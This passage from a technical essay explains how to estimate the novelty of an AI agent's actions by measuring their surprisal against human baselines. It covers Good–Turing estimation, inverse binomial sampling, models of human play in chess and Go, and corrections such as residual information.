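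If n₁ of the N recorded decisions are actions that only one person took, then a share n₁/N of the decisions would be new if compared with all the others. The next person's decision should be new about equally often, so n₁/N estimates the total probability of the actions not yet recorded. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states that the average of this estimate is very close to the average true total, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the gap between the two averages falls in proportion to 1/N.

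The Good–Turing estimate helps check the constants from earlier. Suppose that in the 1,000 decisions with 250 possible actions, people took 50 different actions, 20 of them only once. Good–Turing estimates the total probability of the other 200 actions as 20/1,000, or 2%. Adding 1 to every count would give those 200 actions a total of 16%, and adding 0.01 would give them 0.2%. Adding about 0.1 matches the 2% estimate, and each unseen action then scores 13.3 bits.

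That last step assumes that all 200 are equally likely, which the counts don't support. One unseen action might be asking the supplier for a free trial and another cutting the power cable to the data centre. Both have a count of 0, so any method that uses only counts must treat them alike. *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator* explains that the method estimates totals for groups of equally frequent items because there is too little data to estimate rare items one by one. An evaluator has to know what the actions are to judge that more engineers would ask for the free trial.

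Good–Turing also has a formula for actions that people did take. An action with a count of r gets the probability

[(r + 1)/N] × (n₍ᵣ₊₁₎/nᵣ)

where nᵣ is the number of actions with a count of exactly r. In the computing-bill example, one action has a count of 1 and none has a count of 2. The formula therefore gives renaming every server a probability of zero, even though an engineer did it. In practice, people smooth the counts first and go back to plain frequencies for common items. Han and colleagues object that there is little theory to guide these adjustments and that the results are sensitive to them.

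Their alternative first finds the distribution of underlying probabilities that makes the whole set of counts most likely. It then gives each action the average probability, under that distribution, of actions with the same count. In tests on word frequencies in *Hamlet* and *The Lord of the Rings*, this method beat Good–Turing over a wide range of sample sizes.

Han and colleagues also learned the spread from *Hamlet* and applied it to samples of 20% of the text of Shakespeare's other plays. The resulting method beat Good–Turing on 32 of the 38 plays but did not transfer to *The Lord of the Rings*. Records of one task might therefore help to calibrate scores for another that has few records, provided the two tasks are closely related. The improved method still gives every unseen action the same score.

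These tests measure error by KL divergence, which weights each error by how often the item occurs. If a method is wrong by 5 bits about an action that one person in 10,000 takes, the error adds only 0.0005 bits to the divergence. A method can therefore do very well on these tests and still give poor novelty scores for rare actions.

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no method can reliably estimate the unseen total for every possible distribution. A reliable estimate therefore always requires some assumption about how people spread their choices.

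### Why the logarithm of a frequency is biased

Even where the counts are above zero, taking the logarithm introduces bias. A plain frequency is right on average over many repetitions, but its logarithm isn't. Suppose the true probability is 0.001 and the frequency comes out as either 0.0005 or 0.0015, equally often. The average frequency is correct, but the two scores are 10.97 and 9.38 bits, which average 10.17 instead of 9.97.

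The problem is much worse when the action is never recorded, because an estimated probability of zero gives an infinite score. If an evaluator records 1,000 decisions and the action's true probability is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that nobody takes it. One infinite score makes the average over repeated samples infinite. Leaving out the samples in which nobody takes the action lowers the average to 9.5 bits, which is below the true score of about 10 bits.

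van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, studied this problem for models of human behaviour that can only produce choices, without giving their probabilities. A common repair adds 1 to both the number of matches and the number of draws. With 1,000 draws, it has the following effect on the score.

| True probability | True score (bits) | Average estimate (bits) |
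|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.97 | 9.14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.29 | 9.87 |

After the repair, an action ten times rarer scores only 0.7 bits higher, so the repair shrinks the differences that a measure of novelty should preserve. Averaging over many actions reduces random errors but doesn't remove a bias that shifts the scores in the same direction.

van Opheusden and colleagues compare the situation to losing the first 100 bets on a slot machine. The chance of winning is probably below 1%, but it could be 0.1% or 0.01%. For someone deciding whether to keep playing, the difference hardly matters. For someone estimating the logarithm, each factor of ten is worth 3.3 bits.

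With a fixed number of draws M, no formula can remove the bias for every value of p. The average of any estimate based on the matches is a polynomial in p, which stays finite as p goes to zero, but the surprisal grows without limit.

### Drawing until the action appears

Inverse binomial sampling gets around this by letting the number of draws vary. The evaluator needs a source that can keep supplying human choices for the same situation. New participants would do, and so would a long set of independent records read in random order, or a model of human behaviour. The steps are:

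1. Fix the situation and the action to score.
2. Draw one choice from the human baseline.
3. If it differs from the action, draw again. Stop when the action appears, and call the number of that draw K.
4. Add up 1/k for every k from 1 to K − 1. If the action appeared on the first draw, the score is 0.

If the action first appears on the fourth draw, K is 4 and the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 nats, or 2.64 bits.

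The average comes out right for a simple reason. The term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k draws all miss, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The average of the sum is therefore

(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

and this is the standard series for −ln p, the surprisal in nats.

On average, the method takes 1/p draws, which is 1,000 for redesigning the nightly job and 10,000 for a move as rare as move 37. The standard deviation of a single run's estimate approaches 1.28 nats (1.85 bits) as actions get rarer, but never exceeds that. Averaging about 14 runs reduces it to half a bit for a very rare action, which for move 37 would take about 140,000 draws.

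van Opheusden and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In one, a simulated participant judged over 600 trials whether a pattern leaned left or right. With an average of 2.2 draws per trial, the method recovered the noise in the participant's perception reasonably well. With a fixed number of draws, the estimate was strongly biased below 20 draws per trial.

The method needed few draws there because most responses were likely, so a match usually came on the first or second draw. An evaluator of novelty scores unlikely actions, so each score takes many draws, though the method is still unbiased.

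The method has three requirements. Choices must be discrete, since two choices on a continuous scale would almost never match exactly. The source must be able to produce a choice for this situation given what happened before it, such as the earlier moves in a game. And the action must be likely enough to turn up within the budget. Resampling a fixed set of records doesn't remove the last requirement, because an action missing from the records will never appear.

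In practice, the evaluator sets a maximum number of draws. If the action hasn't appeared after 10,000 independent draws, she uses the rule of three again and can report at least 11.7 bits.

### An exact score, a lower bound or no score

Before looking at the agent's action, the evaluator should set the minimum score her purpose requires, for example 8 bits. She can then decide what to report based on the number of matching, independent decisions and the number of people who took the action.

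- **Exact score.** At least ten people took the action. She reports the score from the count together with its limits. Ten is a convention that keeps the true score within about 1 bit either way. Repeated runs of inverse binomial sampling also qualify if they reach similar precision.
- **Lower bound.** Fewer than ten people took the action, but the bound is above her threshold. She reports log₂(N/3) if nobody took it and log₂(N/4.74) if one person did.
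- **No score.** The bound is below her threshold, or the decisions were not independent or came from a different situation.

Among the 10,000 engineers, redesigning the nightly job scores 9.97 bits, with limits of 9.2 and 10.8. Renaming every server scores at least 11.0 bits, and an action that nobody took scores at least 11.7 bits. Among the 200 engineers with permission, an action that nobody took gets no score because its lower bound of 6.1 bits is below the threshold of 8. The bound would reach 8 bits with 768 such engineers.

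An evaluator can realistically expect ten thousand people to face the same task if it is a laboratory task with a few buttons or a form that thousands of people fill in. Elsewhere, exact situations seldom recur, as the records of professional Go showed. For most of what an agent does, she would have almost no matching decisions, so she could not report a score under this rule. To get one, she needs a model of human behaviour that draws on what people did in similar situations.

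## Using a trained model of human behaviour as the baseline

A model can score an action that nobody in the records took, because it learns from choices that people made in similar situations. In the computing-bill example, counting could not distinguish asking the supplier for a free trial from cutting the power cable to the data centre. A model trained on many other workplace decisions might give the free trial a probability of 1 in 500 and the power cable 1 in a million, for scores of 9.0 and 19.9 bits. The evaluator then has to check whether those numbers can be trusted. Such models are usually measured by how often their top choice matches what people did, but that hardly helps with this check.

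### AlphaGo's model of human play

AlphaGo's designers first trained a network to predict human moves, then trained a copy of it to win. As Silver, Huang and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the data for predicting moves were about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. The players were ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top of the server's scale. The designers set aside a million positions for testing and trained the network on the rest.

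For each position, the network gives every legal move a a raw score z(a) and turns the raw scores into probabilities:

q(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

The sum runs over all legal moves b. No legal move gets a probability of exactly zero, so the infinite scores that trouble simple counting cannot occur. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the average surprisal of the moves that people played:

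loss = −(1/N) Σ log₂ q(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the move a person played in position sᵢ, and N is the number of positions. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when q equals the true human probabilities.

With limited data, rare moves get much less correction than common ones. Each training step raises the raw score of the played move in proportion to 1 − q(a), and lowers the score of every other move in proportion to that move's own probability. A move at 1 in 10,000 therefore has its score lowered very slightly at almost every step, and raised by about 10,000 times as much when somebody plays it. Its final probability depends heavily on those few occasions, in this position or in similar ones.

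The network's top choice matched the human move in 57.0% of held-out positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. This is a strong result, since a typical position has about 250 legal moves. Even a perfect model would fall short of 100%, because the same player doesn't always make the same choice in the same position, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out for chess. A perfect model of the 10,000 engineers would predict "switch off idle servers" every time and be right 60% of the time.

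The 57.0% accuracy measures only how often people played the move the network ranked highest. It doesn't show whether people play a move that the network puts at 1 in 10,000 once in 1,000 positions or once in 100,000. The test positions could have been used to check this for such moves as a group. If 150 of the 250 legal moves in each position had a probability of 1 in 10,000, and those probabilities were accurate, people should have played about 15,000 of them over a million positions. An actual count close to that would have been better evidence for the odds on move 37 than the accuracy is.

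The published odds of 1 in 10,000 may also differ from the network's direct output. AlphaGo's search first applied a temperature adjustment to the network's probabilities, raising each one to a power β and rescaling them to add up to 1. This multiplies the difference in surprisal between any two moves by β, so if β were one half, a move 12 bits less likely than the favourite would end up 6 bits less likely. The search also fed each position to the network in just one of its eight rotations and reflections, picked at random, and a network can give the same move a somewhat different probability when the board is rotated or reflected. The published figure could come from before or after either step.

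The search started from the network that imitated people. Silver and colleagues also had a stronger network, trained further by playing against itself, but the imitating network worked better in the search, presumably because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. The search gave each move a bonus in proportion to the probability that the imitating network assigned to it, and the bonus shrank as the program examined the move more often. The program could still choose a move that people rarely play if the move's estimated value was high enough.

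This describes the AlphaGo of October 2015, and the version that played Lee five months later may have differed. If it used the same training games, the 13.3 bits for move 37 measure how unusual the move was among strong online players. More than a third of the training games were handicap games, in which one side starts with extra stones. Professionals in a title match might have played the move more or less often.

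### Models of players at a chosen strength

The Maia models, which predict human moves in chess, let the evaluator choose the reference population by rating. Chess ratings run from about 500 for weak players to 3,000 for the strongest. The first Maia had a separate network for each rating range, and Maia-2 combined them into one. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which takes as input both players' ratings, the current position and the seven positions before it.

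Maia-3 represents a rating as a weighted average of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5,000. A rating of 1,500 is 70% of the first list plus 30% of the second. The evaluator can therefore choose any rating, including ones at which few or no people have played.

Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions from fast online games.

| Model | Moves predicted correctly | Parameters | Uses earlier moves |
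|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million | Yes |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | 355 million | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion | Yes |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | No |
| Maia | 51.6% | 92 million | No |

Accuracy figures from different test sets are not comparable. *Otter* (2026), a chess model that also uses the clock, reached 55.23%, against the 53.25% that Maia-2's developers reported. But Maia-2 scored 52.0% on the positions in the table, so changing the test set alone can change a model's accuracy by more than a point. The information a model receives has a larger effect. A version of Otter that received only the position reached 47.61%, 7.6 points below the full model.

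The baseline also depends on which data the developers leave out. Monroe and colleagues discarded moves that players made with little time left from both training and testing, because such moves are noisy. Maia-3 therefore describes people who have time to think. It may assign a low probability to a blunder that is common in the last seconds of a game, which would make the blunder look novel. This makes Maia-3 the wrong baseline for comparing an agent with people under time pressure, however accurate it is.

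Maia-3 also overestimates, on average, how surprising the
moves of the strongest players are. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) took Maia-3's 16 most likely moves in each position, added evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish, and trained a second model to correct the probabilities. Between ratings of 2,500 and 2,800, the corrections reduced the average surprisal of human moves by about half a percent. Above 3,000, they reduced it by 18.5% in the fast games that Maia-3 was trained for, and accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The group above 3,000 had only 105 players, but 91% of them became easier to predict.

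Carlson also trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they received the engine's evaluations. The evaluations helped most, by 41%, in positions where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake and the player avoided it. This suggests that Maia-3 underestimates the probability of good moves that strong players find by calculation. A novelty score based on Maia-3 would then be too high for those moves, which matter most to someone looking for inventive play.

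In Go, David Wu's program KataGo includes a network, released in 2024, that imitates human players. The evaluator can set the player's rank or, for professionals, the year. To score a move like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, the evaluator can use professional play from before the match as the baseline, though the network must still estimate the probability of rare moves in that period accurately.

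Carlson repeated the experiment in Go with this network. Search results from KataGo made almost no difference to predictions of amateur moves, but they reduced the average surprisal of professional moves by 1.8% for games from 2014–15 and 2.2% for games from 2025. The professionals of 2014–15 could not have learned these moves from AlphaGo, so they presumably found them by calculation. A network trained on amateur games alone would be even more likely to miss such moves.

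### Why good average prediction does not validate the tail

Suppose that people take an action with a probability of 0.0001 and a model gives it 0.001. The action scores 9.97 bits instead of 13.29. If all the other probabilities keep their correct proportions, the model's average loss rises by

0.0001 × log₂(0.0001/0.001) + 0.9999 × log₂(0.9999/0.999) ≈ 0.001 bits

This sum is the KL divergence of the true behaviour from the model. The first term is small because the action is rare, and the second is small because the model takes very little probability from all other actions. The table compares this error with the reverse error and with a modest error about a common action.

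| True probability | Model's probability | Rise in average loss (bits) | Error in the action's surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 3.3 too low |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 3.3 too high |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.26 too high |

The error about the common action adds 29 times as much to the model's loss as the first error, although it changes the action's score by only a quarter of a bit. A developer trying to reduce the loss will sensibly work on common actions first. Accuracy doesn't change in any of the three cases, as long as the model's top choice stays the same.

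A loss of 0.001 bits can easily be too small to detect on a test set. If the surprisal of individual moves has a standard deviation of 2 bits, the average over a million independent positions has a standard error of 0.002 bits. *Learning to Imitate with Less* also reports perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal in bits. Perplexity reflects the model's probabilities as well as its top choice, but it is still an average over what people usually do.

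Trained models do make large errors in the tail of the distribution. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) found that the expert's move was sometimes outside the network's 40 most likely moves. The paper suggests that a human expert with 40 guesses would practically always include the right move. The network would have given those moves high novelty scores even though another expert would have expected them.

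### Checking the low probabilities

An evaluator usually can't check one rare action in one situation, because that would take thousands of people. She can check many rare actions together:

1. Take human decisions that played no part in training or in choosing the model.
2. For each decision, list the actions to which the model gives a probability in a chosen range, such as 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000.
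3. Add up those probabilities over all the decisions. The total is the number of times people should have taken an action on the lists.
4. Count how often they did.
5. Divide the count by the expected number. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio shows how many bits too high the scores are for the group as a whole.

Suppose the model gives each of 100 actions a probability of about 1 in 10,000 in each of 100,000 decisions. If the model is right, people will choose one of these actions about 1,000 times in total. If they do so 2,000 times, the average probability in this range is half of what it should be, and the scores are about 1 bit too high. If they never do so, the rule of three limits the true expected number to about 3, so the model's probabilities are far too high.

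Carlson's results provide half of such a check. Players rated 2,500 to 2,800 chose one of Maia-3's top 16 moves in 99.9% of decisions, and one of the remaining moves about once in 1,000 decisions. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so 19 moves share this 0.1%, an average of roughly 1 in 19,000 each, or 14.2 bits. Players rated above 3,000 chose a move outside the top 16 about three times as often. To finish the check, an evaluator would compare these frequencies with the total probability that Maia-3 gives to the same moves.

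A group of actions can pass this check even if the model gives each action the wrong probability. For example, the model might assign 1 in 10,000 to every action in a group when the true probability is 1.9 in 10,000 for half of them and 0.1 in 10,000 for the rest. The group's total would be correct, but the scores would be 0.9 bits too high for the first half and 3.3 bits too low for the second.

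This matters because an agent's choices from the tail depend on its skill, with a strong agent picking rare actions that work and a broken one picking rare actions that fail. The evaluator should therefore repeat the check on actions that resemble the agent's. In chess, she could use the low-probability moves that an engine rates as best in their positions. Carlson's finding about tactical mistakes suggests that people play such moves more often than Maia-3 predicts. Maia-3 could still pass a check over all low-probability moves, since most of those are poor moves that people rarely play.

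An evaluator can check a model's probabilities without new human data by comparing them with those of independently trained models. If three models give an action probabilities of 1 in 500, 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 10,000, its novelty scores are 9.0, 11.3 and 13.3 bits, and the evaluator should report the whole range. Because the probabilities differ, at least two of the models are wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the models are right, since models trained on the same records share the gaps and errors in those records, so it helps to compare models with different training data and designs.

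The most direct way to test the model is with new participants. Suppose that the model gives an action a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the evaluator suspects that 1 in 1,000 is closer. She puts 3,000 people in the same situation. The chance that at least two of them take the action is 80% if her suspicion is right and 4% if the model is right. An experiment of this size is large enough to detect an error of 3 bits here, but too small to distinguish 13 bits from 16. If 3,000 people are too many for one situation, she can spread them over hundreds of situations in which the model gives the agent's action a similar probability, and pool the results.

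If the pooled checks show a consistent error, the evaluator can correct the scores in that range. Below the lowest range she can test, the model's probabilities only reflect how it extrapolates from common to rare behaviour, so she should report a lower bound. If the model gives an action a probability of 1 in a billion but has been checked only down to 1 in 20,000, the strongest score she can report is "at least 14.3 bits", not 29.9.

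### An agent in situations that people rarely reach

The MindGym study by Cao and colleagues, discussed earlier, also shows how to build and test a human baseline. MindGym is a set of 25 psychological tasks in which an agent's choices affect what happens next. In one task, the agent pumps up a balloon for points and loses them if the balloon bursts. In others, it draws cards from decks with different payoffs, or accepts or rejects offers to divide money.

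For each task, Cao and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence of events and keeps a running summary of it. Each network predicts a person's next choice from the current options and that person's earlier choices and results. The researchers used data from about 80% of participants for training, 10% for selecting the final version, and 10% for testing. No participant was in more than one group, so the networks could not score well by memorising the people they were tested on.

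In the 23 tasks where people chose from a list of options, the networks' accuracy averaged 37.6 percentage points above random guessing. The other two tasks asked for ratings or estimates on a scale. For 18 of the 23 choice tasks, Cao and colleagues also report a simpler model trained on the same kind of data. It had a lower average surprisal than the network only in a task about paying for information (0.59 nats against 0.67), so it would be the better baseline there.

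Cao and colleagues also checked whether the networks were too confident. If a network's probabilities are right, the average surprisal of people's choices should equal the network's entropy. Over 20 tasks, the two differed by only 0.002 nats. When the networks acted on their own, they also matched people on all 14 features compared, such as how often people switch decks after a loss. These are good signs for ordinary behaviour, but the first check is an average, so it is weak evidence about rare choices.

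The test data also limit how high a score they can support. Cao and colleagues gave every choice a probability of at least one in a trillion, so a single choice can score up to 39.9 bits. Their largest test set, for a task with two options, has 259,830 responses. Even if all of them were independent, the rule of three would support a score of at most 16.4 bits for a choice that never appeared. This hardly affects the study's averages, but anyone using the same networks to score single novel actions would need to switch to reporting a lower bound well before the score reached 39.9 bits.

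Three language models then played the tasks with five forms of memory, and the networks scored each choice given the agent's own history. The next table gives averages over the 20 tasks for which the researchers could estimate KL divergence.

| Who chose | Average surprisal (nats) | KL divergence from the human baseline (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| People not used in training | 0.438 | About 0 |
| The network's most likely choice every time | 0.130 | 0.130 |
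| The best single choice, repeated | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without memory | 0.637 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with its full history | 0.409 | 0.146 |
| A random choice every time | 1.151 | 0.302 |

In 17 of the 20 tasks, repeating a single choice looked more typical of people than the choices people actually made. In the N-back memory task, the useless strategy of always answering "non-match" outscored real people. Its average surprisal (0.249 nats) was almost the same as that of taking the network's most likely answer on every trial (0.248 nats).

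Memory helped mainly by making choices more predictable. The KL divergence changed much less, and none of its changes from the version without memory was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Cao and colleagues warn that scores in states that people rarely visit are extrapolations. The balloon task shows how quickly an agent can reach such a state. People pumped about 37 times per balloon, while the language models averaged between 1.5 and 5.3 pumps. Nearly everyone passes through the third pump, so the records contain plenty of choices there, but very few from someone who has already stopped there on twenty balloons in a row. The network still produces a probability for the next choice, but we can't tell from its test on human histories whether that probability is right.

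An agent's history can also make its odd behaviour look normal. In a task with two rounds of doors, GPT-5.6 Luna with full memory chose the same first door as in the previous round 95.8% of the time. The human baseline did so 49.5% of the time when generating its own choices. Yet Luna's choices had a higher average probability under the baseline than people's did. Once an agent has repeated itself several times, a network trained on people would predict another repetition. Each step then has low surprisal, although hardly any person would produce the whole sequence. Step-by-step scoring therefore needs to be combined with a comparison of whole-sequence features, such as the rate of repetition.

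The direct test, as Cao and colleagues note, is to collect human responses to the histories that agents generate. An easier one is to look for known human habits in unusual situations. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) did this for Maia in games where Maia and Leela, a strong chess engine, took turns at random as a team, which led to positions outside Maia's usual range. Maia still showed most of the human biases examined, but it recommended backward moves, which people tend to overlook, as often as Leela did. If this holds generally in such positions, Maia gives backward moves too much probability and makes them look less novel than they are.

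### Language models as a general baseline

A MindGym network covers one task, and no such network exists for most of what an agent does. A language model trained on a vast amount of human text can give a probability to any action that can be described in words. The chess results show that this can work. GPT-3.5, which was not built to imitate chess players, predicted human moves better than Maia-2, although it was given the game's earlier moves and Maia-2 was not.

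Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence across many tasks in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected Psych-201, a set of written transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They gave a model the transcript up to each response and recorded the surprisal of what the participant did next.

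Base models, which have only learned to predict text, almost always predicted people better than versions that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. These gaps are small but growing. For Qwen, a family of open models, the gap rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

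Post-training must have changed which answers the models rank first, because their accuracy fell. If it had only concentrated too much probability on the top-ranked answer, accuracy should have stayed the same or risen. An evaluator could correct excess concentration with a temperature adjustment like AlphaGo's, which spreads the probability out without changing the order of the options, but no temperature can correct the order itself. A base model is therefore the better starting point, even though assistants are easier to use.

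An evaluator could describe the reference population to the model, for example by saying that the person is a 35-year-old engineer. When Binz and colleagues added participants' age, gender, nationality, education and other details, the effect on predictions of individual choices was between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. Earlier studies found that such descriptions can produce realistic answers for a population as a whole, which is closer to what a novelty score needs. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that adding a description makes a general model a good baseline for experts, and can first test it on recorded decisions by experts.

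Further training on human choices is more promising. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur in *Nature*. They built it by training Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of psychological experiments. In the 2026 study, Centaur predicted people better on tasks outside its training, by 0.28 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.10. This suggests that it learned something about human choice that carries over between tasks. Centaur's first author also led the team that ran this test, so an independent replication would be useful.

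Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu argued in a 2025 paper that Centaur "may have learned a shortcut that explains away psychological tasks". For example, someone who has pressed the left button ten times will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without using the instructions or the payoffs. Success on new tasks doesn't rule out such a shortcut, because people repeat themselves in new tasks too. An evaluator can test for it by changing the instructions or payoffs while keeping the earlier responses the same. If people's choices change but the model's probabilities don't, the model is a poor baseline for that task.

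Cao and colleagues object to how such models are tested. Centaur's tests replay a participant's session, so after every prediction the model returns to what the person really did and never has to continue from its own unusual choice. To measure the effect of this, they had two language models play four tasks both freely and along a fixed sequence of human-like choices. The models would have departed from the fixed sequence at 43 to 53% of the steps. The form of memory that scored best also changed between the two conditions in four of eight cases.

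This is good evidence that replay and free play can give different results, but Centaur wasn't one of the models compared. The objection matters less if the agent being scored stays close to what people do, because replay tests the baseline on histories of that kind. It matters a great deal when the evaluator wants to score the step after an unusual action. Centaur may then give a reasonable first estimate for a task like those it was trained on, but its low probabilities need the same checks as any other model's.

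### Machine output in the human records

A baseline also misrepresents human behaviour if some of its data came from machines. The clearest measurements of this problem come from chess. Carlson checked the accounts behind high-rated games on Lichess, a public chess site, and found that openly labelled bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 12 to 42% of the unfiltered records at ratings of 2,800 to 2,900, and 76 to 98% above 3,000. Club-level records contained almost none.

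When engines supply a large share of the training records, the error in a score can be large. Suppose that engines supply 80% of the records and play a certain move half the time, while people play it once in 1,000 games. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.4002, so the move scores 1.3 bits instead of 10. A move that people play half the time and engines never play scores 3.3 bits instead of 1. The baseline makes engine-like play look ordinary and human play look novel. Models trained independently on the same records would all give these wrong scores.

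Chess sites label many of their bots, but most text on the internet has no label showing whether a machine wrote it. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) had base and post-trained models continue the same openings and measured the continuations' word-for-word overlap with a large collection of human-style text. It reports that post-training moves models' writing away from that text. If such output enters the training data of later models, the baseline they provide will shift towards what assistants write. An agent built on a similar assistant would then get lower novelty scores even if human behaviour hadn't changed.

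So far, text written by AI assistants seems to have done limited damage to general baselines. Binz and colleagues found that newer Qwen base models predict people's choices better than older ones, even though such text has become more common. The newer models might have improved even more on cleaner data, and experiments with a few fixed options may be less sensitive to the problem than open-ended writing or planning. An evaluator who wants to avoid machine output can choose a base model trained before assistants were widely used, but it will be a weaker model of people and will reflect how they behaved several years ago.

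## Turning a probability into a score that can be compared

An evaluator who scores an agent in thousands of situations will want to compare the results. Surprisal is a poor measure for this because it also depends on how many reasonable options each situation offers. Suppose an engineer must pick one of 250 identical servers for a test, and people pick each of them equally often. Every choice has a probability of 1/250 and scores 8.0 bits, though none is unexpected. Fewer than one engineer in ten moved work to a cheaper region, yet that action scores only 3.35 bits.

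### Measuring from the most likely action

Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, proposed a correction that they call residual information. The three researchers work at Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, and they wanted to detect surprising behaviour in traffic. Their score is the surprisal of an action minus the surprisal of the most likely action in the same situation. If m is the most likely action,

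residual information(a) = log₂ q(m) − log₂ q(a) = log₂ [q(m) / q(a)]

All 250 servers score zero, because each is as likely as any other. Redesigning the nightly job scores log₂(0.6/0.001) = 9.2 bits, because people are 600 times as likely to switch off idle servers. The correction subtracts the same amount from every score within a situation, so it doesn't change their ranking. It matters only when the evaluator compares scores from different situations.

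The Waymo researchers wanted the most expected outcome to score zero for two reasons. A measure that stays above zero when a driver does exactly what everyone expects is inconvenient in practice. It also conflicts with how surprised people said they were in an experiment reported in *Modeling Forms of Surprise in Artificial Agents* (Macedo, Reisenzein and Cardoso, 2004).

In that experiment, ten participants read 20 short scenarios about elections and sports matches with two to four possible winners. They gave a probability for each result and rated their surprise at the actual result. When they gave candidate A a 55% chance, B 40% and C 5%, they were not at all surprised if A won. They were also not at all surprised if either of two candidates tied at 40% won, although each was more likely to lose than to win.

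Macedo and colleagues compared the ratings with several formulas, and the best fit came from

log₂(1 + Pmax − P)

where P is the probability of the result and Pmax that of the most likely result. This score runs from 0 to 1. Its correlation with the ratings averaged 0.98, against 0.81 for plain improbability, 1 − P.

The evidence is weaker than that correlation suggests. The researchers arrived at the formula after seeing the ratings they tested it on, and the simpler difference Pmax − P did almost as well, at 0.97. They left surprisal out of the comparison because its range differs from that of the ratings, although a correlation doesn't require equal ranges. Macedo, Cardoso and Reisenzein (2006) later reported that preliminary results from larger experiments with quiz answers and lotteries gave only partial support. The probabilities of the alternatives again affected surprise, but the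 effect was comparatively weak and seemed limited to particular situations. I would therefore justify a zero floor by the case of the 250 servers rather than by people's feelings of surprise, because a novelty score shouldn't reward an agent for picking one of many equivalent options.

A more basic problem is that the formula barely distinguishes between rare actions. It uses the difference between two probabilities, which hardly changes once one of them is close to zero. In the computing-bill example, an action that one engineer in 1,000 takes scores 0.677, and one that an engineer in a million takes scores 0.678. Residual information gives them 9.2 and 19.2 bits.

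A zero floor also means that every action scores zero when a model of human behaviour has no information about a situation and gives every action the same probability. The evaluator then can't tell whether people really choose evenly or the model lacks information.

*Satisficing Mentalizing*, for example, used several models to predict the steps of people moving through mazes on a screen. It tried residual information, the formula of Macedo and colleagues, alongside surprisal because surprisal penalises a step whenever another route is equally good. One model allowed for every goal and belief that a person might have, so it often spread its probability over many directions. A simpler model assumed that the person knew the whole maze and the location of every exit. The broad model did at least as well as the simple one on 39% of 687 runs when scored by total surprisal, and on 55% when scored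 by residual information. An evaluator should therefore test her human baseline with surprisal, which penalises vague predictions, and use residual information only to score the agent.

### Measuring from the average choice

Another correction subtracts the entropy, or people's own average surprisal:

corrected surprisal(a) = −log₂ q(a) − H(q)

A positive score means the action is more unusual than people's choices are on average. For the 250 servers, surprisal and entropy are both 8.0 bits, so every choice again scores zero. The table shows each score for the servers and for the six ways of cutting the computing bill.

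| Action | Surprisal | Residual information | Surprisal minus entropy | log₂(1 + Pmax − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of 250 identical servers | 7.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off idle servers | 0.74 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Negotiate a discount | 1.74 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Move to a cheaper region | 3.35 | 2.62 | 2.04 | 0.59 |
| Redesign the nightly job | 9.97 | 9.23 | 8.65 | 0.68 |
| Delete the backups | 9.97 | 9.23 | 8.65 | 0.68 |
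| Rename every server | 13.29 | 12.55 | 11.97 | 0.68 |

Subtracting the entropy makes people's average score exactly zero in every situation, so an agent's average can be compared across tasks. People's average residual information, by contrast, is 0 bits when they pick a server and 0.58 bits when they cut the bill, so an agent that copied them perfectly would look slightly more novel when cutting the bill. The corrected average can also fall below zero if an agent is more predictable than people, as with a policy that always answers "non-match" in the N-back task.

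Residual information is easier to estimate because it needs only two probabilities, one of which belongs to a common action. Calculating the entropy requires the whole distribution, which may cover thousands of actions.

The two corrections differ most when one action is common and people's other choices are spread thinly. If half of people would apologise, in 1,000 equally likely wordings, and the other half would say nothing, each wording has a surprisal of 10.97 bits. Its residual information is 9.97 bits, because silence is 1,000 times more likely than any one wording. Subtracting the entropy of 5.98 bits instead leaves 4.98 bits. Both results are far too high for an apology that half of people would make.

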